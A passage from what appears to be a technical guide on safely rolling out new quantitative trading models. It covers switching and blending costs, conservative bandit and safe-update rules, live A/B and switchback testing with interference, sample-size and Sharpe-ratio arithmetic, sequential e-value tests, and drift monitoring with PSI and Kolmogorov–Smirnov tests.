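One remedy is to trade fewer stocks instead of shrinking each position. The $1 million of step 1 could fund five full-size positions of $200,000 each. This tests real impact early, but measuring it takes time. If each order takes an hour, ordinary price moves during that hour have a standard deviation of about 78 basis points, so getting the standard error down to 5 basis points takes about 250 orders, or 50 trading days at five orders a day.

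The live model's records are a quicker source because that model already trades at full size. In the Tokyo data, *The "double" square-root law* (2025) found that all market orders seem to move prices in the same way on average, whoever sends them. A firm can therefore estimate Y from the live model's large orders and use it to predict the candidate's costs, if both models trade similar stocks in a similar way.

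### Moving from the old positions to the new

Part of the cost of replacing a model is the trading between the two sets of positions:

switching cost = sum of the differences between old and new targets × trading cost

If the old model's target position in a stock is $3 million long and the new model's is $1 million short, switching models means trading $4 million of that stock. If these trades total $40 million across all stocks and trading costs 5 basis points, each switch costs $20,000, and switching back costs about as much again. A firm that switches every week spends about $1 million a year on these trades alone.

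The firm can avoid the cost of switching at once by letting the candidate make all new trades while the old model's positions stay open until they would have closed anyway. Suppose this takes 20 trading days and the gap between the old and new positions shrinks steadily. If the new positions would earn $2,000 a day more than the old ones, waiting costs about $20,000, the same as switching at once. If the advantage is larger, the firm should switch immediately, but it rarely knows the advantage precisely enough to tell.

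A blend is another option:

target position = (1 − w) × old model's target + w × new model's target

The firm raises w, the candidate's weight, from 0 to 1. If the targets stay the same, four increases of 25 percentage points cost $5,000 each, so a complete changeover still costs $20,000. Raising the weight in steps saves money when the candidate fails. Abandoning it at 25% costs a total of $10,000, including the reversal, compared with $40,000 for a full switch and reversal.

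Blending also cancels opposing trades. If one model would buy $1 million of a share and the other would sell $1 million, an equal blend trades nothing, whereas two separate portfolios would each incur trading costs. Blending can also reduce risk. If both models have a Sharpe ratio of 1 and their returns have a correlation of 0.8, an equal blend has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.05, before counting the savings on trading costs.

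A blend of the old and candidate models sends combined orders, so the firm can't tell how the candidate's own orders would have filled. An immediate switch gives clean records from the first day but exposes the firm to the candidate's faults at full position size. Small separate portfolios suit the early steps, when the firm is still looking for faults, and a blend suits the later steps, when switching costs more.

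### Rules that cap the loss against the live model

The steps and budgets above come from judgement. Some formal methods instead calculate how much a firm can use a new model without doing too much worse than it would have with the old one.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards and sees only the result of the option chosen. At every point in time, total expected profit must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the live model alone would have earned:

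budget = expected profit so far − (1 − α) × days × live model's average daily profit

Each day, the algorithm calculates a range for each model's average profit and tentatively picks the model whose range has the higher top. If that is the candidate, it then calculates what the budget would be if the candidate's true average were at the bottom of its range. If that budget is negative, it uses the live model instead.

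Suppose the live model earns an average of $10,000 a day and α is 10%. Each day of live trading adds $1,000 to the budget. If the candidate could plausibly lose as much as $20,000 a day on average, using it for one day takes $29,000 from the budget, so the live model must trade for 29 days first. As results accumulate, the candidate's lowest plausible daily average rises. Once it passes $9,000, the candidate can trade without reducing the budget.

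That could take many years. Suppose the candidate's true average is $12,000 a day with a standard deviation of $100,000. The lower end of an ordinary one-sided 95% range then typically reaches $9,000 after about 3,000 trading days, or 12 years. The ranges in Wu and colleagues' method are wider still, because they must hold on every day at once. A trading firm can shorten the wait by running both models at the same time and comparing their profits. If the two models' daily profits have a correlation of 0.95, the wait falls to about 300 trading days.

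Even 300 days is long enough for the market to change, and the guarantee assumes that each model's average profit stays fixed. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) tested how much a similar assumption matters, using a simulated product recommender. The related method they tested replaces the old policy only when it is 95% confident that the new one is better. It never installed a worse policy when users' interests stayed fixed, but it did so 20% of the time when they changed slowly and 12% of the time when they changed fastest. The rate was lower with the fastest change because the data were noisier, so the method made fewer updates.

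Chandak and colleagues' own method fits a trend to each policy's past results and compares forecasts of future performance. It kept the failure rate between about 5% and 7%. But it assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the policy's actions don't affect how the environment changes. India's closing auction violated the first assumption because the change came overnight, and a firm violates the second if rivals learn about its signal from its trades.

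*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a method for software releases that is closer to the four-step schedule. The firm sets one loss budget for the whole rollout and a maximum chance of exceeding it, then divides that chance among the steps. If the maximum is 5%, split equally among four steps, each gets about 1.3%. The algorithm makes each step as large as this allows, given the results so far. In four kinds of simulation, the loss exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, within the 5% allowed. In a fifth, the new version got worse at every step, and the algorithm failed to control the risk because it chose each step's size from earlier, better results. A trading signal that fades as more money follows it would cause the same problem. The method also assumes that one user's result doesn't affect another's, but a model's orders in the same share affect each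 other's prices.

Trading positions cause a further difficulty because they last beyond the day of the decision, so a firm that returns to its live model still owns what the candidate bought. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions have lasting effects, going back to the old policy may not rebuild the budget immediately.

One method needs no assumption that the market stays the same. Sani, Neu and Lazaric, in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, blend a new algorithm with an old one and adjust the blend after every result. Applied to a rollout, the live model keeps a fixed weight, and the candidate's weight changes daily:

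candidate's share = candidate's weight ÷ (candidate's weight + live model's weight)

new candidate's weight = old candidate's weight × (1 + η × d)

Here d is the candidate's profit minus the live model's, both at full size, divided by the largest daily difference that the firm considers possible. η sets the speed of adjustment and can be at most 0.5. If the two weights add up to 1 at the start, the blend can never fall further behind the live model than:

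maximum shortfall = −ln(live model's weight) ÷ η × largest daily difference

The proof uses the logarithm of the total weight. Each day, this logarithm rises by at most η times the blend's gain over the live model, or falls by at least η times the blend's shortfall. The total weight starts at 1 and can't drop below the live model's fixed weight, so the shortfall that can accumulate is limited, whatever the market does.

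Suppose the largest possible difference is $1 million a day, the candidate starts with a weight of 0.1, and η is 0.5. Then the maximum shortfall is about $211,000. If the candidate does $100,000 a day worse than the live model, its share shrinks from 10% towards zero and the total shortfall levels off at about $210,000. If it instead does $20,000 a day better, its share reaches 50% after about 220 trading days, or later if results are noisy.

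This guarantee has weaknesses too. It can fail if the two models' results differ by more than $1 million in a day, which is most likely in a crash or after a software fault. The firm also needs both models' full-size results every day, so it must estimate the full-size market impact of a model that is trading at only part of that size. Finally, the formula ignores trading costs. When the share is near 50%, a day on which the models' results differ by $200,000 moves the share by about 2.5 percentage points. If the models' target positions are $40 million apart, that change requires $1 million of trades, which cost $500. A year of such days would cost $126,000, more than half of the supposed maximum shortfall.

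Slow rollouts also conflict with frequent retraining. The four-step schedule takes 35 trading days to reach full size, so a firm that retrains every 20 days will have another candidate ready before the first rollout finishes. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, plan a series of updates while limiting the expected number that make things worse. In their analysis, if the ratio of average improvement to noise halves, the firm should wait about four times as long between updates. They assume that the data keep the same distribution and that later candidates are better on average, so the only drawback of waiting is that improvements arrive later. In a market that drifts, the live model also gets worse during the wait. A firm that must retrain often could therefore use the full schedule only for new designs and a shorter one for routine retraining, with hard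 limits on how far the new positions may differ from the old.

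## A/B comparison of the old and new models in live trading

To learn whether a candidate trades better than the live model, the firm needs an A/B comparison, which divides trading between the two models at random. A candidate can pass every step of a rollout without the firm learning this.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Suppose a firm replaces its execution model on 1 March. Slippage averaged 6 basis points in February and averages 8 in March, so the new model looks worse. But March was more volatile, and the old model would have averaged 9. The firm sees only the sum of two effects:

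change after the update = effect of the update + effect of the market

In this example, the update cut trading costs by 1 basis point, while changes in the market raised them by 3. If the firm had flipped a coin to choose the model for each order in March, both models would have traded in the same market, and their average costs would have been about 9 basis points for the old model and 8 for the new one.

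Running both models at once does not give a fair comparison if traders choose which orders each one gets, because they might send most of the difficult orders to the new model.

| Model | Easy orders | Difficult orders | Average slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live model | 900 at 4 basis points | 100 at 20 basis points | 5.6 basis points |
| Candidate | 100 at 3 basis points | 900 at 18 basis points | 16.5 basis points |

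The candidate is better at both kinds of order but looks three times as expensive overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) found it in American retail trading in *Who Is Minding the Store?*. Retail brokers send their customers' orders to wholesalers, firms that fill the orders themselves. The cheaper wholesalers attracted more orders from the brokers whose orders cost the most to fill, so the wholesalers were hard to compare using public totals.

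To get around this, Huang and colleagues made about 150,000 trades with their own money. They sent identical orders for random stocks at random times through several brokers at once. Within a single broker, the cost gap between the most and least expensive wholesaler was 42% to 151% of that broker's average cost. In a related experiment with 85,000 simultaneous orders, *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, 2025) found that the average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% across six accounts.

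Sending identical orders at the same moment gives a very precise comparison, because both orders face the same market. This was possible here because Huang and colleagues traded only about $100 at a time, or one share if the price was higher. Two simultaneous buy orders for $1 million of the same stock would push up each other's prices.

### What to assign at random

The natural unit for comparing execution models is the client's order. The software should pick the model after the order arrives, and one model should handle the whole order, since the pieces of an order affect each other's prices. If a trader later moves the order to the other model, the firm should still count it under the model the software picked, so that traders' preferences don't affect the comparison. It also helps to hide from traders which model is handling an order, though *The role of pilot studies in financial regulation*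 lists the difficulty of doing so among the weaknesses of market experiments.

Investment and market-making models create their own orders, so the firm has no incoming orders to assign to the old or new model. Comparing the models' slippage would also be unfair, because a model with better forecasts buys just before prices rise, which makes its slippage look high. *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm, 2026) explains that measuring a trade's effect requires knowing what the price would have been without it, and that a simple regression of prices on trades mixes this effect with the information behind the trade. The firm therefore has to assign stocks or periods to each model and compare profits after costs.

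If the firm assigns each stock to one model for the whole test, a model can hold a position for weeks without passing it to the other. But stocks differ a great deal, and a takeover bid for one of them can decide the result. The firm can reduce this problem by pairing similar stocks and flipping a coin to decide which model trades which stock in each pair.

A firm can also reassign stocks to the two models at random every day, so that the unit of the experiment is one stock on one day. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops balanced designs of this kind for online experiments on many items. In trading, each model would get half the stocks each day, and each stock would spend half its days with each model. This keeps a bad day or an unusual stock from favouring either model. The design suits models that close their positions by the end of each day.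 Otherwise, the candidate starts the day holding stocks that the live model bought.

In a switchback test, one model handles all trading for a block of time, then the firm randomly picks the model for the next block. The main difficulty is carryover, the effect of one block on the next. Suppose a market maker uses 30-minute blocks, and its results in the first five minutes of each block depend on positions and resting orders from the previous block. If the models strictly alternate, a sixth of each block reflects the other model, and the measured difference between the models is only two-thirds of the true one. With a coin flip before each block, the previous block used the other model only half the time, and the measured difference is five-sixths of the true one. Discarding the first five minutes of each block removes the bias but loses a sixth of the data.

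Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, studied systems in which the influence of past states fades at a steady proportional rate. They found that the error of a standard switchback shrinks only with the cube root of the test's length, so halving the error takes a test eight times as long, compared with four times without carryover. Discarding the data from the start of each block brings the rate almost back to what it would be without carryover.

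The period discarded after each switch must be at least as long as the carryover, which may last minutes for a market maker but weeks for an investment model. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against switchbacks where carryover is large, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly. An investment model that holds positions for weeks usually has at least the first two problems.

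Switchbacks also produce less evidence than they seem to. Twenty trading days of six and a half hours contain 260 half-hour blocks, so a market maker might record a million fills in that time but make only 260 random assignments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that precision depends on the number of assignments.

One way to account for this is a randomization test, which recalculates the difference under many other assignments the coin could have produced. If fewer than 5% of them give a difference as large as the real one, the result is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes nothing about how profits are distributed. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) extends it to carryover by reshuffling only sections in which one model ran throughout, though the firm must still know how long the carryover lasts.

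### Algo wheels

Large investors often run a permanent comparison of this kind between outside brokers, using an algo wheel, which is software that allocates an investor's orders among brokers' execution algorithms. They use it both to cut costs now and to collect data on each broker. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a BIS report by a group of central banks, found that 64% of surveyed currency traders who used such algorithms could choose among five to ten providers.

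Some wheels pick brokers at random with fixed probabilities. Others send more orders to whichever broker has done best, which saves money during the test but weakens the comparison. If one of two brokers gets only 10% of the orders, the test needs 2.8 times as many orders in total as an even split. Changing the percentages causes a worse problem, because a broker that received most of its orders in a volatile month will look expensive. The firm should therefore compare brokers only within periods when the percentages stayed the same.

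Even in a well-run wheel, the differences to be detected are small and the data are very noisy. *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost* (Eisler and Muhle-Karbe, 2024) models all-day orders for 2,000 S&P 500 futures contracts. The bid-offer spread cost each order 1 basis point, but slippage had a standard deviation of about 58 basis points because the market moved while the order was trading. After 1,000 orders, the expected t-statistic for the spread cost was only 0.54.

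Eisler and Muhle-Karbe then measured each order against the average midpoint during its execution instead of the price at the start. Since the order trades all day, most of the market's movement affects both the order's average price and the average midpoint, so it cancels when they are compared. The standard deviation fell to about 9 basis points and the t-statistic rose to 3.57.

That average midpoint also includes most of the order's own market impact, so a broker that pushed prices further could score just as well. A second measure, designed for impact, gives more weight to price changes early in the order, when most of the impact builds up. Using it raised the t-statistic from 0.95 to 7.32. All these figures come from a mathematical model with plausible settings, so the gain on real orders may be smaller.

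Outside brokers may also behave differently because someone is measuring them. *What Does Best Execution Look Like?* (Ernst, Malenko and colleagues, 2024) found that three large retail brokers allocated orders by past performance, and that wholesalers competed on price because they knew this. Huang and colleagues found that when a new wholesaler began filling orders for the broker Robinhood, the existing wholesalers cut their costs by 14% on average. A firm that compares two of its own models avoids this complication.

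### When the two models affect each other

Random assignment gives a valid comparison only if each unit's result doesn't depend on which model the other units get. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. It can easily happen when two models trade in the same market, because each model's orders appear in the order book that the other uses as input and move the prices at which the other trades.

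In 2005 the American securities regulator, the SEC, tested the repeal of the "uptick rule", which let traders sell short only after a price rise. It suspended the rule for every third stock in an index of 3,000, ranked by trading volume. *Potential pilot problems* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2019) found that short sellers became more aggressive in those stocks and less aggressive in the others, probably because they moved from the second group to the first. Because of this interference, comparing the two groups overstated the effect of the repeal.

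In 2007 the SEC abolished the rule for all stocks. This time short sellers became more aggressive even in stocks where the rule no longer applied, perhaps because they could now easily sell whole baskets of stocks, so the standard comparison understated the effect. Boehmer and colleagues could not be certain of the reasons. But the bias had opposite directions in two changes to the same rule, so a trading firm can't assume that interference always favours the candidate.

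Prices also react to the firm's combined orders. Using 7.7 million institutional orders, *Co-impact* found that the market responds to the net amount investors are buying or selling, without distinguishing individual orders. Suppose each model manages half the money and places an order worth 1% of a stock's daily volume, which moved the price by 20 basis points in the earlier impact example. If both models buy, the price moves by 28 basis points, as it would for one full-size order. If one buys and the other sells, the two effects cancel, and both models' trading costs look lower than they would be at full size. The more often the models disagree, the more the test understates the candidate's costs.

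A difference in timing can make one model falsely appear better. Suppose both models receive an order to buy the same stock at the open. The candidate buys at once, and its impact still adds 10 basis points to the price when the live model buys in the afternoon. The test shows a 10-basis-point advantage for the candidate that will disappear when the candidate trades alone.

A firm can reduce interference by keeping the models further apart, but each step makes the test slower or more expensive.

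| What the firm assigns | Interference that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Client orders | Both models may trade one stock at the same time | Very little |
| Stocks | Trades in related stocks, such as two oil companies | Fewer units, and models can't offset risks across all stocks |
| Groups of related stocks | Links between groups | Perhaps 25 units instead of 500 |
| Stock-days | Related stocks, and positions left from the day before | Closing or handing over positions each evening |
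| Time blocks for the whole system | Carryover | Few units, discarded data and switching trades |

The firm can also try to measure the interference. Boehmer and colleagues note that spillovers are easiest to estimate when there are many separate groups and the proportion treated varies between them. A firm that trades in many countries could give the candidate 20% of the orders in some markets and 80% in others, assigning markets to the two shares at random. If the live model's costs differ consistently between the two sets of markets, the models are affecting each other.

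### How many orders the test needs

Suppose slippage varies from order to order with a standard deviation of σ, and each model gets n independent orders. The measured difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2 ÷ n). At 5% significance, the firm declares a difference if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference, δ, must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

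δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2 ÷ n)

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ ÷ δ)²

With a standard deviation of 50 basis points and a true difference of 1 basis point between the models, the test needs about 39,000 orders per model. A firm that splits 500 orders a day between the two models would finish in about 157 trading days. Detecting a difference of half a basis point would take four times as long, or two and a half years.

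These differences are still worth finding. If the average order is $1 million, saving 1 basis point is worth $50,000 a day to this firm. *Experimentation, Iteration and Collaboration* (Basar, 2021) reports that A/B tests of execution algorithms at the broker BMO can last several months, and that fractions of a basis point can decide which broker wins a client.

Reducing the noise helps much more than adding orders. With the noise levels in Eisler and Muhle-Karbe's model, switching to the average midpoint would cut the orders needed to detect a 1 basis point difference in spread cost from about 54,000 per group to about 1,300. A firm can also subtract the part of slippage it can predict from other data. If the market index's move during each order explains 40% of the variance, the 39,000 orders needed would fall to about 23,500.

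Lin and Crespo (2026) point out in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* that data from during a test often predict its outcomes better than data from before it. But the firm must not adjust for anything the models can influence. If one model causes a price jump and the analysis subtracts the jump, the result won't count the jump against that model.

The formula can also underestimate the number of orders needed. Slippage has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one order in 1,000 comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 basis points instead of 50. The test then needs about 55,000 orders per group. A pilot of 500 orders has a 61% chance of containing none of these high-variance orders, so the firm would probably plan a test that is too small.

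Capping extreme values shortens the test but changes what it measures. Suppose the candidate saves 1 basis point on each of 999 orders and loses an extra 1,500 on the thousandth. On average it is half a basis point worse than the old model, but with differences capped at 200 basis points it appears 0.8 better. The firm should report both the capped and uncapped averages and examine the worst orders individually.

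Large orders affect the firm's financial results more, but weighting the average by order size adds noise. If a tenth of the orders are ten times as large as the rest, a size-weighted average needs about three times as many orders as an unweighted one for the same precision.

Orders in the same stock on the same day tend to be affected by the same price move. If the firm assigns all m orders in a stock-day to the same model, and their results have a correlation of r, the required number of orders grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten orders per stock-day and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, and the test needs about 110,000 orders per group, or 11,000 stock-days.

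### Comparing two Sharpe ratios

For investment models the unit is usually a day of profit, and the waiting times are much longer. Suppose two strategies have the same annual volatility, σ, their returns have a correlation of ρ, and their annual Sharpe ratios differ by D. The difference between their annual returns has an average of D × σ and a standard deviation of σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ)). After T years, the expected t-statistic is therefore:

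t = D × √T ÷ √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Setting this to 2.80, for the same 5% significance and 80% power, gives:

T = 15.7 × (1 − ρ) ÷ D²

| Correlation between the two strategies | Years to detect a Sharpe ratio difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 |

As in a paired shadow test, correlation between the two models' returns makes their difference easier to detect because shared market moves cancel. *A post hoc test on the Sharpe ratio* (2019) found the same pattern in simulations of several strategies at once. If the volatilities differ, the firm should first scale both strategies to the same risk, or the riskier one may look better only because it takes larger positions. Having to estimate the volatilities lengthens the test only slightly, by about 1% with normally distributed daily returns, Sharpe ratios of 1 and 1.5, and a correlation of 0.95.

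Serial dependence affects the wait more. If each day's difference between the strategies has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous day's, the wait grows by about 22%, from 3.1 years to 3.8. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019) provides tables of the smallest statistically significant Sharpe ratio for a given record length and degree of dependence.

A live test can't easily get both high correlation and low interference. Two strategies that trade the same stocks at the same time may have a correlation of 0.95, but they move each other's prices. If the firm gives each strategy half the stocks, they interfere less, but their correlation might fall to 0.5, and the test would then take 31 years instead of three. A paired shadow trial has high correlation without the interference, but it can't measure real fills. So for most investment models, it is more practical to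 compare forecasts in shadow and use the live test to measure trading costs, since each day provides many orders.

### Checking the results early

A firm trading live will not wait 157 days before looking at the results, but the 5% error rate applies only to a single check at a time chosen in advance. If two models are equally good and the firm checks at five evenly spaced times, stopping as soon as the difference is significant, it will declare a false winner about 14% of the time. With 20 checks, the false-winner rate is about 25%. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that this rate approaches 100% if the checking never ends.

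One remedy for repeated checking is to plan the checks and raise the threshold for significance. With five evenly spaced checks, requiring 2.41 standard errors each time instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Another remedy is a test that stays valid however often the results are checked. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) brought this idea to commercial A/B testing. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation in which such a test kept the false positive rate below 5% through more than 200 checks, while ordinary tests went far above it.

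Many of these tests use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the live model.

Suppose the market maker runs its two models in pairs of half-hour blocks, six pairs a day, and flips a coin to decide which model goes first. It discards the start of each block, as before. An imaginary bettor starts with $1, and after each pair the firm updates the bettor's wealth:

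new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × d ÷ $10,000)

Here d is the candidate's profit minus the live model's, capped at $10,000 either way, and λ is the fraction of wealth at stake, say 0.5. If the candidate wins the first pair by $1,000, the wealth rises from 1 to 1.05. If it then loses the second by $3,000, the wealth falls to 0.89. The firm declares the candidate better if the wealth ever reaches 20.

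If the candidate is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the bettor's average wealth can't rise above $1. Reaching $20 more than one time in 20 would push that average above $1, so the chance of a false positive is at most 5%, no matter how often the firm checks. The coin flip keeps the bets fair even if the second half hour of each pair tends to be busier.

Suppose the candidate really earns $200 more per pair on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of $2,000. The test then takes an average of about 600 pairs, or 100 trading days. Half of the tests finish within about 75 days, but one in five takes more than 140. A conventional one-sided test with a fixed sample size and 80% power would always take about 103 days.

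The speed of the test depends on the bet size, λ. With λ at 0.1, the average test takes about 1,700 pairs. With λ at 1, the wealth hardly grows because the losses cancel the gains. The firm can adjust λ as it learns, as long as it fixes each bet before seeing the result.

A confidence sequence serves the same purpose for estimates. It is a series of ranges, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. After 600 pairs, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the average difference would extend about $160 on either side of the estimate, while a confidence sequence tuned for tests of this length would extend about $250.

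The extra width is needed because the firm may look at the results at any time. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) describes tests with the usual threshold as often very conservative, and *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that they often lose substantial power when the maximum sample is fixed. A firm that can commit to looking on one date, or on a few, may do better with a conventional plan. A stronger reason to use e-values is that they remain valid under complicated dependence over time. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) makes this argument for judging the skill of investors who keep changing their strategies.

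Multiplying the bets works only if the firm knows the result of each bet before it places the next. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that the simple product fails for forecasts over longer horizons, whose outcomes overlap, and describes two corrections. An investment firm can often avoid the problem by betting on each day's profit instead of each 20-day forecast.

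Retraining can also force the test to start over. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) proposes that, in automated strategy research, a newly specified strategy must not inherit evidence from before its specification. Under this rule, a firm that retrains its candidate every 20 days should reset the bettor's wealth to $1 each time, so a test that needs 100 days will never finish. The firm can instead compare two procedures, such as "retrain monthly on two years of data" and "retrain monthly on one year". Evidence then accumulates across versions but, as in a walk-forward test, it applies to the procedures rather than the latest models.

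### Ruling out harm and proving an improvement

Firms need less evidence to stop a candidate model than to adopt it, because a bad model loses money every day it keeps trading, and loses more in a larger test. Stopping a good model by mistake delays a small gain and sends the model back for more tests.

The market maker can run a second bet in the opposite direction, with a minus sign before λ, and stop the candidate when that bet's wealth reaches 5. If the candidate is no worse, the chance of a false alarm is at most 20%. If it loses $200 per pair, the second bet reaches 5 after about 325 pairs on average, or 54 trading days. A threshold of 20 would take about 100 days to reach and would cost the firm roughly another $56,000.

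The size of the difference matters as well as the strength of the evidence. Suppose slippage has a standard deviation of 50 basis points and the new model is as good as the old one. A firm then needs about 3,400 orders per group for an 80% chance of ruling out, at a one-sided 5% level, that the new model is worse by 3 basis points or more. Ruling out a loss of 1 basis point or more takes about 31,000 orders per group. The firm in the earlier example could therefore rule out serious harm in 14 trading days, long before it could show a 1 basis point improvement.

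For a routine retraining, it may be enough to show that the new model is not worse than the old one by more than a small margin, since the live model gets more out of date during a longer test. A new design that is more expensive to run or harder to understand should have to improve performance by enough to justify the added expense or difficulty. In both cases, the firm should choose the required margin before the test starts. A result of "no significant difference" after 500 orders is consistent with the new model being several basis points worse.

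### What a valid result covers

Even a fair comparison covers only the market conditions during the test. Suppose a candidate saves 2 basis points relative to the old model on calm days but costs an extra 6 on turbulent ones. A test over 60 calm days will correctly show a saving of 2. Over a year in which 20% of days are turbulent, the average saving is only 0.4, and if 30% are turbulent, the candidate costs 0.4 more than the old model. Adding more orders from calm days can make the result more statistically significant, but it can't reveal the extra cost on turbulent days.

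*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) builds confidence sequences for the average difference between two forecasters up to the present, without assuming that the difference stays constant. Even a correct average can hide a reversal. If the candidate is better by 2 basis points for 100 days and then worse by 1 for 50 days, it is still better by 1 on average. The firm should therefore also examine recent results on their own, for instance with the CUSUM charts described later, and report the difference separately for calm and turbulent days.

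The firm can also keep comparing the models after the switch by leaving a small random fraction of orders with the old one. If the old model gets 5% of 500 daily orders, or 25, and is 1 basis point worse on orders of $1 million each, this costs $2,500 a day. After 100 trading days the measured difference has a standard error of about 1 basis point, so the firm would probably notice if the new model had become 3 basis points worse than the old one, but not if it had become 1 basis point worse.

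## Detecting drift in inputs, predictions and order execution

Monitoring starts with a live model's inputs, forecasts and orders because they can reveal many faults within seconds or days, and most of these signals need no labels. A fault might take years to show up in profits.

### From the data feed to the order

Almost every signal has a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Signal | Fault it can reveal | Harmless event that looks similar |
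|---|---|---|
| Data feed | A frozen or delayed feed | A trading halt, or a share that rarely trades |
| Features | A wrong unit or a missing field | A volatile week |
| Forecasts | The wrong model file or damaged weights | News that moves many shares the same way |
| Positions and turnover | A program that has lost count of its fills | An index rebalancing |
| Rejected orders | An expired login or outdated exchange rules | Prices that move past the price collar |
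| Fill rate | Quotes that the system cancels too late | An unusually busy day |
| Slippage | Badly timed or badly routed orders | Higher volatility |
| Response time | An overloaded machine | A rush of messages at the open |

Monitoring starts with the data feed because everything else depends on it. Many exchanges number their messages, so a jump from message 5,000 to 5,003 means that two are missing. A price that hasn't changed for ten minutes is harder to judge, so the firm can compare it with a second supplier's. Stock splits can also cause errors. After a two-for-one split, a $200 share trades at about $100, and the model's input will show a 50% fall unless the software adjusts the price history.

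The firm tracks each feature's share of missing values and the distribution of the remaining values. It should also track the correlations between features, because two features can each keep their usual distribution while the relation between them changes.

Small shifts in the forecasts matter most near the decision threshold. Suppose the forecasts for 500 stocks average zero with a standard deviation of 3 basis points, and the firm buys any stock with a forecast above 5 basis points. It normally buys about 24 stocks, but if a fault adds 1 basis point to every forecast, it buys about 46.

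The next things to monitor are positions, which should match the broker's records, and turnover, which is the value traded divided by the value of the portfolio. If turnover jumps without a matching change in the forecasts, the order software probably has a fault.

Execution signals are easy to misread. A market maker's fill rate can rise because its system cancels old quotes too slowly, and those extra fills lose money. The firm should therefore check how prices moved after each fill before treating a higher fill rate as an improvement. It should also adjust slippage for volatility, since under the square-root impact law, costs double when volatility doubles. Average response time can stay low even when some responses are very slow. If 99% of responses take 1 millisecond and the rest take 50, the average is only about 1.5 milliseconds.

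### Comparing two distributions

The population stability index (PSI), a standard measure in credit scoring, summarises how far a distribution has moved. The firm divides a feature's range into bins and compares p, the share of reference data in each bin, with q, the share of recent data:

PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)

Suppose the feature is each share's recent volatility, with bins that each held a fifth of the reference data.

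| Bin | Reference, p | Recent, q | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.135 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the objection that these thresholds do not account for the sample size or the number of bins.

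*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) uses the result that, when nothing has changed, the PSI is approximately distributed as (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the two sample sizes and B is the number of bins. In the five-bin example, with a very large reference sample and 50 recent observations, chance alone gives a PSI above 0.19 about 5% of the time, so 0.135 is unremarkable. With 500 recent observations, the 5% level falls to 0.019, and 0.135 is clear evidence of a change. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 observations in each sample.

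Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches of census data from an unchanging distribution and raised an alarm when the PSI exceeded 0.2. Batches of 50 observations triggered false alarms on all 30 days, while batches of 200 triggered them on an average of 1.6 days.

Statistical significance is still a poor measure of the effect on trading. The fault that added 1 basis point to every forecast gives a PSI of only about 0.11 with ten bins, which barely counts as a "small change", yet the fault nearly doubles the number of shares the firm buys.

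The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every possible value, it compares the share of each sample at or below that value, and it uses the largest gap. At the 5% level, the two samples differ if:

largest gap > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

In the volatility example, the two lowest bins contain 40% of the reference data but 25% of the recent data, a gap of 15 percentage points. The alarm threshold is 19 points with 100 observations in each sample and 8.6 points with 500, so the gap triggers an alarm only with the larger samples.

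Both methods assume that observations are independent, but trading data rarely are. Measuring today's volatility for 500 stocks gives 500 numbers, but they mostly rise and fall together. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as precise as the average of three independent values. A test that treats them as 500 independent values will raise an alarm after many ordinary market moves.

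### Detectors that run continuously

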